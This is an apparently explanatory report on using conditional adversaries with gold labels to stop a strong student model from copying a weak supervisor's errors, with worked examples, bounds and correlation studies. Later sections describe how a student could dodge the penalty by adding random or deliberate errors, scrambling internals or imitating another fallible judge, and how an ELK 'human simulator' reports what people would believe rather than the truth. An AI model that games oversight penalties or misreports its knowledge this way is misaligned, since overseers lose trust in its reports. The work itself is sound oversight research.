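# Conditional adversaries that penalize a student model for depending on a weak supervisor, given the true label

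## Weak supervisors, gold labels and copied errors

Weak-to-strong training teaches a task to a capable machine-learning model using labels from a less capable model or person. Researchers study it because people may come to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot reliably check. The weak supervisor's labels contain mistakes, and the capable model can learn either to do the task correctly or to imitate the supervisor, including its mistakes.

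One proposed safeguard is a conditional adversary, a second model that predicts the supervisor's label from the capable model's output and the correct answer. If the output improves the prediction beyond what the correct answer alone allows, the capable model is penalized. The correct answers come from a small set of examples with trusted labels. The method comes from fairness research, where it keeps a model's predictions from depending on attributes such as sex. There appear to be no published trials of it in weak-to-strong training, so the evidence comes from fairness studies and from weak-to-strong studies that had other purposes.

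### Training on weak labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, set up the standard experiment at OpenAI. A small model stands in for the human supervisor. The researchers fine-tune it on correct labels for some task, such as judging whether an answer to a science question is right, and then have it label new examples. A much larger pretrained model, the student, trains on those labels and never sees the correct ones. Another copy of the large model trains on correct labels to show how well it can do the task.

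Let X be an input, such as a question with a proposed answer, and let Y be its gold label, a trusted label taken as the truth. W is the weak supervisor's label for the same input, and S is the student's output. Training pushes S toward W, but the student's users want S to match Y.

The usual score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (gold-trained accuracy − supervisor's accuracy)

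A PGR of 1 means that the student did as well with weak labels as it would have with gold labels. A PGR of 0 means that it is no better than its supervisor, and a negative PGR means that it is worse. In one experiment by Burns and colleagues, AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, labeled images for a student built on a much better vision model. AlexNet classified 56.6% of the test images correctly, the student 64.2%, and the same kind of student trained on gold labels 74.9%. The weakly supervised student therefore gained 7.6 of a possible 18.3 points, a PGR of about 0.42.

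Students beat their supervisors in almost every setting the OpenAI team tried. On language tasks, GPT-4 with a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half of the gap. When the task was to predict which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer, students usually recovered only about a tenth.

### How a student comes to copy

The training objective rewards a student for copying its supervisor, so it is not obvious why the student should do better than the supervisor at all. Suppose the student is large enough to represent the supervisor's function. The supervisor's label depends only on the input, so the supervisor itself is the function that best fits W across all inputs. With unlimited weak-labeled data, a student that fits the labels perfectly ends with S = W everywhere and a PGR of zero. The student can improve on the supervisor only if something keeps it from fitting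 the labels fully, such as a shortage of data, a short training run, or supervisor errors that are hard for it to represent.

Busbridge and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, saw language models approach this limit. They trained large models on the outputs of smaller ones and varied the amount of training text from 8 billion to 512 billion tokens (fragments of words). The larger model could outperform its teacher when text was limited, but with enough text its error rose again and eventually matched the teacher's. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a similar pattern for linear regression, with a teacher and a student of equal capacity and no early stopping. The student outperforms the teacher only with an intermediate number of weak labels, because with fewer labels it gets too little signal and with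 more it inherits the teacher's noise.

Signs of copying had already appeared in 2023, well short of that limit. Burns and colleagues compared the student's answers with the supervisor's on test inputs and found consistently high agreement, often noticeably higher than the supervisor's own accuracy. Suppose a supervisor is right on 70% of inputs and a student agrees with it on 80%. Even if the student matches every correct label, the other 10 points of agreement must fall on inputs where the supervisor is wrong, so the student repeats at least a third of the supervisor's errors.

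Common errors are weaker evidence than they look, since two models can fail on the same hard question without either copying the other. The training curves are more telling. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy against gold labels often rose at first and then fell, well before it had gone through the training data once. A student that gets worse at the task as it fits the weak labels better is losing answers it used to have, and the difficulty of the questions cannot explain that. (Stopping at the peak would have kept part of the gain, but finding the peak takes gold labels.)

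In the same experiments, however, larger students agreed with the supervisor's errors less than smaller students did. This was surprising because larger students had more capacity to fit those errors, and the training pushed them to do so. Burns and colleagues suggested that pretrained models have trouble fitting the mistakes of other, smaller models, at least with limited fine-tuning data.

This may carry over poorly to human supervisors. In a further test, the team made copying trivial by adding a sentence stating the supervisor's label to every prompt. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002. Future models may resemble that test more closely, because they learn from large amounts of human text and may predict human judgments, including mistaken ones, very well. The 2023 trend toward less copying was observed in models of the GPT-4 generation, with supervisors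 whose mistakes were hard to imitate.

### What theory says about overfitting

Work since 2023 has made the tension in the training objective precise. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, measured both error and disagreement by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of predicted probabilities lies from another. They proved that

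supervisor's error − student's error ≤ C × √(disagreement between student and supervisor)

where C is a positive constant. The student can improve on the supervisor only to the extent that it disagrees with it, and disagreement is the very quantity that training minimizes. If training cuts the disagreement by a factor of 100, the largest possible gain shrinks by a factor of 10. The bound works in both directions, so it also permits a student that is somewhat worse than its supervisor. In their experiments on judging which chatbot replies are harmless, Yao and colleagues saw this happen. As they trained for more passes over the weak labels, the accuracy of GPT-2-XL dropped below the 90.95% of its much smaller supervisor, GPT-2-Base.

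*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) follows a student's training over time in a simplified image-recognition problem. It proves that, with abundant weak-labeled data, a student that stops training early enough predicts the true label even on training examples that the supervisor labeled wrongly. In the paper's simulation, the supervisor was right 85.1% of the time, and a student trained on 20,000 of its labels came close to perfect test accuracy. Further training then lowered the accuracy, in runs of this kind often to the supervisor's level or below. With only 2,000 labels, the student fitted them closely and still ended up more accurate than the supervisor. A student can therefore fit its training labels closely and still do well on new examples, and how much harm the close fit does depends on the amount of data. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*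 (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models overfitted significantly to supervisors' wrong labels in work on two mathematics benchmarks.

According to Li and Cai (2026) in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, a linear student copies the parts of its supervisor's error that it can represent and may filter out the rest. In their example, the supervisors in two cases have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 in one case and 6 in the other. The supervisor's accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to how much of its error a particular student will copy.

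Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, proved that the student's expected error is at most the supervisor's error, minus the disagreement between the two, plus a remainder. If the student disagrees at random, the remainder is large enough to cancel the benefit. To benefit from disagreeing, the student has to depart from the supervisor W where W is wrong and follow it where W is right, but the weak labels alone do not reveal which inputs are which.

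### Two kinds of independence

Fairness researchers have studied a structurally similar problem. A lender wants a model to predict whether applicants will repay, without the predictions depending on some protected attribute. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, compared two versions of this requirement. Demographic parity requires the prediction to be independent of the attribute, so the model approves the same share of applicants in every group. Equalized odds, which they introduced, requires independence given the true outcome. Among people who will repay, the model must approve the same share in every group, and likewise among people who will default.

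Hardt and colleagues objected that demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor whenever the groups differ in their true rates of repayment. This objection is decisive when the attribute is the supervisor's label, because the labels of a supervisor that is usually right correlate with the truth, so a correct student's answers must correlate with them too.

In this example, half of 100 inputs have Y = 1 and half have Y = 0, and the supervisor is right on 80% of each half. The table shows how often S = 1 for a perfect student and for one that copies the supervisor exactly.

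| Student | All inputs, W = 1 | All inputs, W = 0 | Inputs with Y = 1, W = 1 | Inputs with Y = 1, W = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect (S = Y) | 80% | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| Copy (S = W) | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Demographic parity compares the two columns for all inputs, and both students fail it. Enforcing it would make a student less accurate than the supervisor. The supervisor gives the label 1 to 50 inputs, of which 40 have Y = 1, and the label 0 to the other 50, of which 10 have Y = 1. A student that satisfies parity must output 1 equally often in both groups, say on 25 inputs in each. It then misses at least 15 true cases in the first group and raises at least 15 false alarms in the second, so it is right on at most 70 inputs, while the supervisor is right on 80. No other common rate does better. All 30 errors of the best such student fall on inputs that the supervisor labeled correctly.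 A more accurate supervisor lowers the student's maximum accuracy further. If the supervisor is right 90% of the time, the student can be right at most 60% of the time.

Equalized odds avoids this. In the present notation it requires S to be independent of W given Y, which for a yes-or-no task means

P(S = 1 | W = 1, Y = y) = P(S = 1 | W = 0, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1.

A perfect student passes because its output does not vary once Y is fixed, while a student that copies the supervisor fails as badly as possible. Among inputs with Y = 1, the supervisor is right where W = 1 and wrong where W = 0, so the condition compares how the student performs where the supervisor is right with how it performs where the supervisor is wrong.

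### What a gold set adds

Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, turned demographic parity and equalized odds into training penalties. Their adversary receives only the prediction for demographic parity, and the prediction plus the true label for equalized odds. Burns and colleagues cited this work among the remedies for known biases, and described their own setting as an especially hard case of debiasing because the bias is unknown.

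In the fairness experiments, the training data include both the true outcome and the protected attribute for each person. In weak-to-strong training, only the true label Y is missing. The supervisor's label W, which takes the place of the protected attribute, is easy to obtain for every input the supervisor can label. Without Y, we cannot separate the inputs the supervisor labeled correctly from those it got wrong, so we cannot make the comparison that equalized odds requires.

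A gold set is a small set of inputs that have both a true (gold) label and a weak label. Building one requires that someone can establish the truth for at least some inputs, perhaps through slow and expensive expert review. If the supervisor is right 80% of the time, a gold set of 500 inputs will contain about 100 known mistakes. The weak-labeled pool may run to tens of thousands of inputs, but these have only the weak label W. The student learns the task mainly from this pool, where training keeps pulling S toward W, while the adversary can be applied only to the gold set.

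## What independence given the true label requires of a student

With a gold set, we can check the equalized-odds condition by counting errors. For a yes-or-no task, it holds when, within each true class, the student errs at the same rate where the supervisor is right and where it is wrong. The difference between the two rates is the error gap:

error gap in class y = P(S ≠ y | W ≠ y, Y = y) − P(S ≠ y | W = y, Y = y)

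A positive gap means that the student errs more often where the supervisor errs.

The comparison has to be made within each class, because pooling the classes can create a gap or hide one. Suppose each of two classes has 500 inputs, and the supervisor mislabels 40% of the first class and 10% of the second. The student errs at random on 20% of the first class and never on the second, so within each class its errors are independent of the supervisor's. But over all inputs, it errs on 40 of the 250 that the supervisor got wrong (16%) and on 60 of the 750 that the supervisor got right (8%). This 8-point difference arises only because the student and the supervisor both make most of their mistakes in the first class.

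### Four students

Now consider 1,000 inputs, half of them in each class, and a supervisor that is right on 80% of each class. It mislabels 200 inputs in all. Four students differ in where their errors fall, and each divides its errors evenly between the classes:

- The imitator repeats every weak label.
- The independent student is right on 90% of inputs. It errs on 80 of the 800 inputs that the supervisor labeled correctly and on 20 of the 200 that it mislabeled, which is 10% of each.
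- The partial copier is also right on 90% of inputs, but all 100 of its errors repeat errors of the supervisor.
- The perfect student makes no errors.

The error gap needs a separate number for each class and suits only yes-or-no labels. A more general measure is the conditional mutual information I(S;W|Y), or conditional dependence. It is the amount by which learning S reduces our uncertainty about W when we already know Y:

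I(S;W|Y) = H(W|Y) − H(W|S,Y)

H is entropy, the average remaining uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. Conditional dependence is zero exactly when S and W are independent given Y. Zhang and colleagues used the same two entropies to analyze their adversary. In this report's notation, H(W|Y) is the lowest average loss an adversary can reach from the true label alone, and H(W|S,Y) is the lowest it can reach when it also sees the student's output. Conditional dependence is therefore the most that any adversary can reduce its average loss below H(W|Y) by using the student's output.

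If we know only the true class, the weak label is wrong with probability 0.2, which amounts to 0.72 bits of uncertainty. Knowing the partial copier's answer as well reduces that uncertainty. On the 100 inputs where the copier is wrong, the supervisor is always wrong too, so no uncertainty remains. On the other 900, the supervisor is wrong 100 times, which leaves 0.50 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.9 × 0.50 = 0.45 bits, so the conditional dependence is 0.72 − 0.45 = 0.27 bits.

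| Student | Accuracy | Agreement with W | Error gap in each class | Conditional dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator | 80% | 100% | 100 points | 0.72 bits |
| Independent student | 90% | 74% | 0 | 0 |
| Partial copier | 90% | 90% | 50 points | 0.27 bits |
| Perfect student | 100% | 80% | 0 | 0 |

Ordinary training on weak labels rewards agreement with W. The imitator agrees with W most, although it is the least accurate student. The partial copier's agreement is 10 points higher than the perfect student's and 16 points higher than the independent student's, although the partial copier and the independent student are equally accurate.

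Conditional dependence can change while the error gap stays the same. If the supervisor were right 99% of the time, an imitator's error gap would still be 100 points, but its conditional dependence would fall to 0.08 bits because so few weak labels would differ from the true labels. Unlike conditional dependence, the error gap can also be negative. With a supervisor that is right 80% of the time, a 90%-accurate student whose errors all fall where the supervisor is right has an error gap of −12.5 points and a conditional dependence of 0.03 bits. A penalty on conditional dependence slightly penalizes this student, even though it corrects all of the supervisor's mistakes.

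### Why the best-fitting independent student is the perfect one

Independence alone is easy to achieve. As Hardt and colleagues point out, a constant prediction or a coin toss satisfies equalized odds. The condition becomes useful when combined with training on the weak labels.

Suppose again that the supervisor is right on 80% of each class, and take a student with accuracy a whose errors are independent of the supervisor's within each class. The two agree when both are right or both are wrong:

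agreement = 0.8a + 0.2(1 − a) = 0.2 + 0.6a

Each additional point of accuracy adds 0.6 points of agreement with the supervisor, up to a maximum of 80% for a perfect student. A student can exceed 80% only by sharing the supervisor's errors more often than chance, which the condition rules out. So among students that satisfy the condition, the perfect one fits the weak labels best.

The conclusion extends beyond yes-or-no answers if we measure fit by the mutual information I(S;W), the amount by which S reduces our uncertainty about W. When S and W are independent given Y, S can help to predict W only through what it indicates about Y. A standard result of information theory, the data processing inequality, then gives

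I(S;W) ≤ I(Y;W)

so no independent student predicts the weak labels better than the truth does. In the example, the perfect student's output carries 0.28 bits about W and the independent student's 0.17. The partial copier reaches 0.53 bits and the imitator 1 bit, but both violate the condition. Equality requires that, for someone who knows S, learning Y would not improve the prediction of W any further. When Y has two values and W depends on Y, this happens only if S determines Y.

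This is derived from standard results. No published theorem appears to state it for weak-to-strong training, although research on related problems comes close.

In practice, training would add a penalty to the objective, since it is hard to enforce the condition exactly. The chain rule for mutual information shows how heavy the penalty must be:

I(S;W) = I(Y;W) + I(S;W|Y) − I(Y;W|S)

The student's fit to the weak labels equals the fit of the truth, plus the student's conditional dependence, minus whatever Y could still add to the prediction of W for someone who knows S. If we charge the student for its conditional dependence at a penalty weight λ, the total becomes

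I(S;W) − λ I(S;W|Y) = I(Y;W) − I(Y;W|S) − (λ − 1) I(S;W|Y)

For any λ above 1, the right-hand side is at most I(Y;W), and a student reaches that value only if both subtracted terms are zero. With two classes and an informative supervisor, S must then determine Y. At λ = 1, the imitator scores 1 − 0.72 = 0.28, the same as the perfect student, and at lower λ it scores higher. The threshold of 1 assumes we can measure both quantities exactly, in the same units and over the same inputs.

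### What the argument assumes

First, independence must hold exactly, over the whole population of inputs on which we measure the fit. The inequality does not apply to a student that is independent of the supervisor on the gold set but copies it everywhere else.

The supervisor must also be informative. If W does not depend on Y, every independent student has I(S;W) = 0, and a constant student fits the weak labels as well as a perfect one. A barely informative supervisor gives the student little incentive to be accurate. If the supervisor is right 55% of the time, a student with accuracy a agrees with it at a rate of 0.45 + 0.1a, so 10 points of accuracy add only one point of agreement. With more than two classes, the supervisor's labels must distinguish every pair. If it labels foxes and wolves in the same proportions, a student that merges the two fits the weak labels as well as one that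 separates them.

A further assumption is that the student can represent Y. Suppose the student can reach at most 90% accuracy and errs only on inputs that the supervisor also gets wrong, because those inputs are hard for both. The condition excludes this student even though it has copied nothing, because it has the same statistics as the partial copier.

Finally, someone has to turn the student's output into an answer. An output that determines Y may still have the labels reversed, since a student that always gives the opposite of the truth has the same mutual information with W as a perfect one. The cutoff can also be wrong. Suppose the supervisor gives the label 1 to 40% of the inputs with Y = 1 and to 10% of those with Y = 0. A student that outputs probabilities, and fits W as well as independence permits, will output 0.4 for every input with Y = 1 and 0.1 for every input with Y = 0.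 This separates the classes perfectly, but the usual cutoff of 0.5 makes every answer 0. A few gold labels are enough to place the cutoff between 0.1 and 0.4. Moving the cutoff preserves independence, since Hardt and colleagues note that if a score satisfies equalized odds, so does any prediction derived from that score alone.

### Assuming independence and imposing it

Older methods for learning without gold labels assume that the data already satisfy independence given the true label. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, use the pattern of agreement among observers to estimate how often each one makes mistakes in patient records when nobody knows the patient's true response.

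A simplified version shows why independence makes this possible. With balanced yes-or-no labels, two raters with accuracies p and q, each equally accurate in both classes, agree at a rate r such that

2r − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

provided that their errors are independent in each class. Three raters yield three such equations, which determine all three accuracies if every rater is better than chance. Add to the example a third rater that is right 70% of the time and errs independently of the others. It agrees with the supervisor on 62% of inputs and with the independent student on 66%, while the supervisor and the student agree on 74%. Solving the equations recovers the correct accuracies of 80%, 90% and 70%. If the partial copier replaces the independent student, its agreement with the supervisor rises to 90%. The same equations now put the supervisor's accuracy at 89% and the student's at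 an impossible 102%, because they count shared errors as evidence of accuracy.

Co-training, another method of this family, applies the assumption to the inputs. *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training* (Blum and Mitchell, 1998) considers examples that divide into two views, such as the words on a web page and the words in the links that point to it. If the supervisor sees only one view, the student sees only the other, and the views are independent given the true class, then the supervisor's mistakes act as random noise for the student, with a fixed rate in each class. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) uses this reduction to prove that, under a further technical condition, some learning algorithm approaches the lowest possible error as the amount of unlabeled data grows. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) relies on the same reduction to train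 a classifier on one set of features with labels predicted from another.

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, restate Blum and Mitchell's theorem in a form that applies directly to a weak supervisor. If α is the supervisor's error rate within a class, then in that class

student's error ≤ (student's disagreement with W − α) / (1 − 2α)

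For the independent student in the example, the bound is (0.26 − 0.20) / 0.60 = 0.10, which is its actual error rate. An independent student's disagreement is lowest at α, where its error is zero. This is the same conclusion as in the derivation above, but it rests on an assumption about the data.

Lang and colleagues consider that assumption unrealistic when the supervisor is itself a model, because no outside process adds noise to the labels and the supervisor gets certain inputs wrong every time. In one of their experiments, a rule that counts the words "incredible" and "horrible" supplied the weak labels for a set of film reviews, and the student was a simple classifier built on a pretrained text model. Among positive reviews containing these words, the rule was wrong 33% of the time, so an independent student would have disagreed with it on at least 33% of them. In five training runs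 the student never disagreed on more than 29%, so it must have shared the rule's errors more often than chance. Its own error rate in that class reached 35%. Among negative reviews, where the rule was wrong 11% of the time, the student's error rate never exceeded 4%. If the highest error and disagreement rates in each class come from the same run, the student's error rate was higher when the rule was wrong than when it was right, by about 36 points for positive reviews and 11 points for negative ones.

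The closest published result to the mutual-information argument is a theorem by Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Water from Two Rocks*. In their running example, the goal is to predict whether a startup will succeed from the company's features and a survey of amateur investors. They consider training a predictor on each source and choosing the pair with the highest mutual information. They proved that this pair gives the correct probabilities of the outcome, up to a renaming of the labels, if the two sources are independent given the outcome and a uniqueness condition holds. The independence assumption fails if, for instance, both sources contain the sex of the chief executive.

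Uniqueness fails when one of the sources is a noisy label of the outcome, as it is here. A predictor of the noisy label then scores as high as a predictor of the truth, because S and W are trivially independent given W itself. Kong and Schoenebeck conclude that only side information can rule out such solutions. In weak-to-strong training, a method that only looks for a hidden variable that makes S and W independent therefore cannot reject a student that imitates the weak supervisor. Gold labels provide side information by fixing that variable as Y.

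A conditional adversary does not require the supervisor and student to have independent inputs. They may read the same text and respond to the same irrelevant details, since the condition applies only to the student's final output. A student that always predicts the true label satisfies the condition whatever pattern the supervisor's errors follow.

The method needs gold labels, and no quantity of weak labels can replace them. Li and Cai constructed two cases with the same inputs, weak labels from two supervisors and trained students, but different true labels. In one case, the first supervisor's student has a mean squared error 1 higher than its supervisor's, and in the other its error is 3 lower. They also found that an independence assumption can help if it requires each supervisor's noise to be uncorrelated with the outputs of students trained on the other supervisors, which the usual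 assumptions about the supervisors' own errors do not guarantee. With at least three supervisors, this assumption leaves one unknown number in the problem of how to weight them, and gold labels can supply it. Even then, whether a student improves on its supervisor remains undetermined.

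## When accuracy and independence come apart

A perfect student satisfies the independence condition, but real students make mistakes, and a more accurate student is not always more independent of the supervisor. The adversary may penalize an accurate student that has copied nothing, yet give no penalty to a student that has not learned the task.

### Shared difficulty

Suppose that half of the inputs are easy and half are hard. The supervisor is right on 95% of the easy inputs and 55% of the hard ones, and the student on 99% and 85%. The student has copied nothing, so at each level of difficulty its errors are independent of the supervisor's. All these rates are the same in both classes. For 20,000 inputs, the counts are:

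| Inputs | Supervisor wrong | Student wrong on these | Supervisor right | Student wrong on these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 500 | 5 (1%) | 9,500 | 95 (1%) |
| Hard | 4,500 | 675 (15%) | 5,500 | 825 (15%) |
| All | 5,000 | 680 (13.6%) | 15,000 | 920 (6.1%) |

The error gap is zero at each level of difficulty but 7.5 points overall. Hard inputs account for 90% of the supervisor's errors and only 37% of its correct labels, so the overall comparison mostly sets hard inputs against easier ones. In general, if errors are independent at each level of difficulty, then within a class

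error gap = Cov(student's error rate, supervisor's error rate) / p(1 − p)

where the covariance runs over the levels of difficulty and p is the supervisor's overall error rate. Here it is 0.014 / 0.1875 = 0.075. The gap is positive whenever the inputs that are harder for the supervisor tend to be harder for the student too.

The conditional dependence in this example is 0.009 bits, about 1% of the 0.81 bits that an imitator of this supervisor would have. Mild shared difficulty therefore adds little to the student's penalty, but shared difficulty may be stronger in practice.

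Mistakes in the gold labels have a similar effect. Suppose the student is perfect, the supervisor is right 80% of the time, and 2% of the gold labels are wrong at random. On the mislabeled inputs, the student is always marked wrong and the supervisor usually is, so the student appears to have an error gap of 7 points.

### How strongly models' errors correlate

Studies of shared error usually report a correlation, ρ, between two models' errors. Within a class, it converts to an error gap as follows:

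error gap = ρ × √( s(1 − s) / p(1 − p) )

where s is the student's error rate. In the example above, ρ is 0.12. Published figures for language models are mostly higher, even when neither model has trained on the other's labels for the task.

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had 15 open models judge whether claims were true, and looked only at the false claims, which keeps the true class fixed. The errors in the models' answers had an average correlation of 0.25, which would give the student in the example a gap of 16 points. Simple classifiers that read the models' internal activations made fewer errors, but those errors were at least as strongly correlated. Gorbett and colleagues suggest that errors cluster on claims that are hard for every model, such as popular misconceptions.

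Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a higher average, 0.39, among nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On items whose correct answer was "contradiction", the average was 0.48.

Some studies of numerical answers report even higher correlations. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports 0.64 to 0.67 for rough estimates of quantities, and an audit showed that mistakes in the answer key were not the main cause. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlate at 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. These figures cannot be converted into error gaps because they pool all outcomes. For example, when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster errs in the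 same direction.

Stronger models may share more errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared over 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that both erred chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Pairs of more accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when the models had different developers. When there are more than two possible answers, a shared preference for one wrong answer increases the models' dependence given the true label, even if they err together no more often than chance.

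Choosing a supervisor from a different model family helps only a little. With one type of classifier, Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. In Kohli's panel, the difference was 0.05, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different families. These comparisons only pair models with other models, so they don't show how strongly a model's errors correlate with a human supervisor's.

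### Three ways to allow for it

One remedy is to also give the adversary the difficulty D of each input and penalize I(S;W|Y,D). In the example, this removes the unfair penalty completely. In practice, it requires a measure of difficulty, which few datasets have. Burns and colleagues constructed several. For language tasks, one measure was the size of the smallest model that reliably got an input right, and another came from GPT-4's judgments of which of two questions was easier. They compared GPT-4's scores with human ratings and with the confidence of weak models. The three agreed fairly well on mathematics but not on some language tasks. GPT-4 tended to rate longer questions as harder, although the extra context could make them easier for small models.

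A plausible measure of difficulty can miss most of the correlation between models' errors. Kohli measured each item's difficulty by how much 100 people disagreed on its label. Shuffling each model's errors among items of similar difficulty preserves any correlation that this measure explains, and the average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06. The unexplained correlation could come from misconceptions that the models share, or from kinds of difficulty that human disagreement does not capture. In either case, an adversary that also received this measure of D would still penalize students that had copied nothing.

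A difficulty measure D can also predict the supervisor's errors too well. If D identifies exactly which inputs the supervisor gets wrong, then on a yes-or-no task Y and D together determine W, and I(S;W|Y,D) is zero for every student, including one that only copies the supervisor. Conditioning on the whole input has the same effect when the supervisor always gives the same label to the same input. D should therefore be coarse and should not come from the supervisor. This makes the supervisor's own confidence a risky choice, although it is the easiest measure to obtain.

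A second remedy is to tolerate some dependence and penalize only the excess, but it is hard to choose how much to tolerate. If a student copies the supervisor on a random fraction c of inputs and answers independently on the rest, its error gap is exactly c. An allowance of 16 points would spare a student that doesn't copy but whose errors have a correlation of 0.25 with the supervisor's, but it would also let a student whose errors are otherwise independent copy on 16% of inputs. The right allowance also varies from case to case. In the study by Gorbett and colleagues, the share of false claims that both models accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29% across model pairs and datasets.

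The third remedy is to measure the allowance by training the same pretrained model on gold labels instead. This model has never seen the supervisor's labels, so its error gap estimates what shared difficulty alone would produce. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) trained the models needed for this comparison, using 12 pairs of supervisor and student on 15 language tasks. On test inputs that the supervisor got wrong and the gold-trained model got right, the students trained on weak labels were right 71.9% of the time and wrong 28.1% of the time. A lack of ability does not explain those errors, because the same model could answer these questions after gold training. Copying may explain many of them, although two training runs of one model also differ by chance.

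In the same experiment, the weakly trained students were right on 42.2% of the inputs that the supervisor got right and the gold-trained model got wrong. Goel and colleagues attribute this to knowledge that the students gained from the supervisor, though chance must account for part of it on yes-or-no tasks. Gaining this knowledge makes a student more accurate, but it also widens the error gap because it removes errors only where the supervisor is right. A penalty on dependence therefore discourages a student from learning knowledge that only the supervisor has.

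The gold-trained baseline also needs many gold labels, some for training and others for measuring the gap. With few training labels, the baseline model will be less accurate, and its gap will not match that of a better student. Using the student before any training on weak labels as the baseline avoids the need for gold training labels. Goel and colleagues measured the overlap between the student's and the supervisor's errors at that stage. The larger the overlap, the less the student gained from weak-to-strong training, even after they adjusted for the difference in accuracy between the two models (a partial correlation of −0.35). But an untrained student may do the task badly and may make errors on different examples than it would after training.

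### Lowering the penalty by adding errors

Without an allowance, the student in the example can close its gap in two ways. It can do better on hard inputs, which the method is meant to encourage but the student may be unable to do, or it can do worse on easy ones. If its accuracy on easy inputs falls from 99% to 85%, it errs on 15% of inputs whether the supervisor is right or wrong. This closes the gap but lowers overall accuracy from 92% to 85%. Fairness research has a precedent for this. When Zhang and colleagues equalized two groups in census data, one group's error rate rose.

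Training on the weak labels counteracts this. The supervisor labels most easy inputs correctly, so errors there reduce agreement with W, in this case from 73.8% to 67.5%. Adding these errors raises the previous section's objective, I(S;W) − λ I(S;W|Y), only when the penalty weight λ exceeds about 3.9. When λ is below about 1.9, the student can raise the objective by adopting the supervisor's answer on some of the inputs where the two disagree. Between these values, neither change raises it. The earlier threshold of 1 was for a student that can represent the truth, which this one cannot. The range also depends on the error rates, which we would have to estimate from gold labels.

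Random errors are a less efficient way to reduce the gap. If a student reverses each answer with probability f, its error gap is multiplied by 1 − 2f, so reversing 10% of an imitator's answers reduces the gap from 100 points to 80. With a supervisor that is right 80% of the time, the same reversals cut the conditional dependence by half, from 0.72 to 0.36 bits. Random errors therefore reduce an adversary's penalty proportionally more than they reduce the error gap.

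A student that always gives the same answer does not depend on the supervisor at all, but it matches only half of the weak labels if the classes are balanced. The loss on weak labels penalizes this student less when one class is rare. If 5% of inputs are positive and the supervisor is right on 80% of each class, a student that always answers "no" agrees with the supervisor on 77% of inputs, while a perfect student agrees on 80%.

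### The human simulator

Randomization also defeated a proposal for a related problem. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, ran a contest for ways of eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report information in its internal state. In the standard example, one model, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show in a vault that holds a diamond. A second model, the reporter, takes the predictor's internal state as input and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter on cases where they are confident of the answer.

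Two different reporters fit such data. A direct translator reports what the predictor's state represents, while a human simulator reports what a person watching the footage would believe. They differ when, for instance, a thief takes the diamond and makes the camera show it still in place. The simulator then reports that the diamond is there. Burns and colleagues treat a student's imitation of its weak supervisor as this kind of failure.

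Some contestants noticed that a human simulator gives the same answer whenever the footage is the same, while a direct translator's answers also vary with what happened. They proposed rewarding reporters whose answers were harder to predict or more sensitive to the predictor's state. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. The reporter can use the predictor's state to pick at random one of the situations a person would consider possible given the footage. If a person would be 90% sure that the diamond is there, the reporter says so 90% of the time. Its answers now vary with the predictor's state but reveal nothing more about the diamond. If simulating a person is much simpler than translating the predictor's state, simulating a person with added randomness is also simpler than translating it.

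This trick works less well against a conditional adversary. The proposed reward was for any variation, whereas the adversary checks whether the answers still help predict the human label once the truth is known. A reporter that gives the human answer 90% of the time still fails that check. To pass completely, it would have to stop following human beliefs, and it would then fit the human labels less well.

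However, the adversary needs gold labels for cases in which people are mistaken. If the gold set contains only cases that people judge correctly, then W = Y, and conditional dependence is zero for both a human simulator and a direct translator. In the vault example, people may be unable to detect a well-hidden theft, so the cases that distinguish the two reporters may never enter the gold set.

Another group of entries, closer to the conditional adversary, proposed training an auxiliary model to predict human behavior from the reporter's activations and penalizing the reporter if this worked. The Alignment Research Center's counterexample was a human simulator whose internal workings are scrambled so that the auxiliary model cannot use them. A yes-or-no output cannot be scrambled in this way, because an adversary that receives only S and Y has just four cases to learn. The objection does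 apply when the output is a long text or a set of activations.

### Imitating a different judge

A student can also avoid the penalty by imitating another source whose errors are unrelated to the supervisor's. For example, the supervisor might be a small model, while the student learns to give the answer that most websites give. Entrants in the same contest proposed training on a series of increasingly careful human judgments, hoping the model would extrapolate to the truth. The Center replied that the model might instead learn to predict a judge who is more careful than any in the training data but still fallible.

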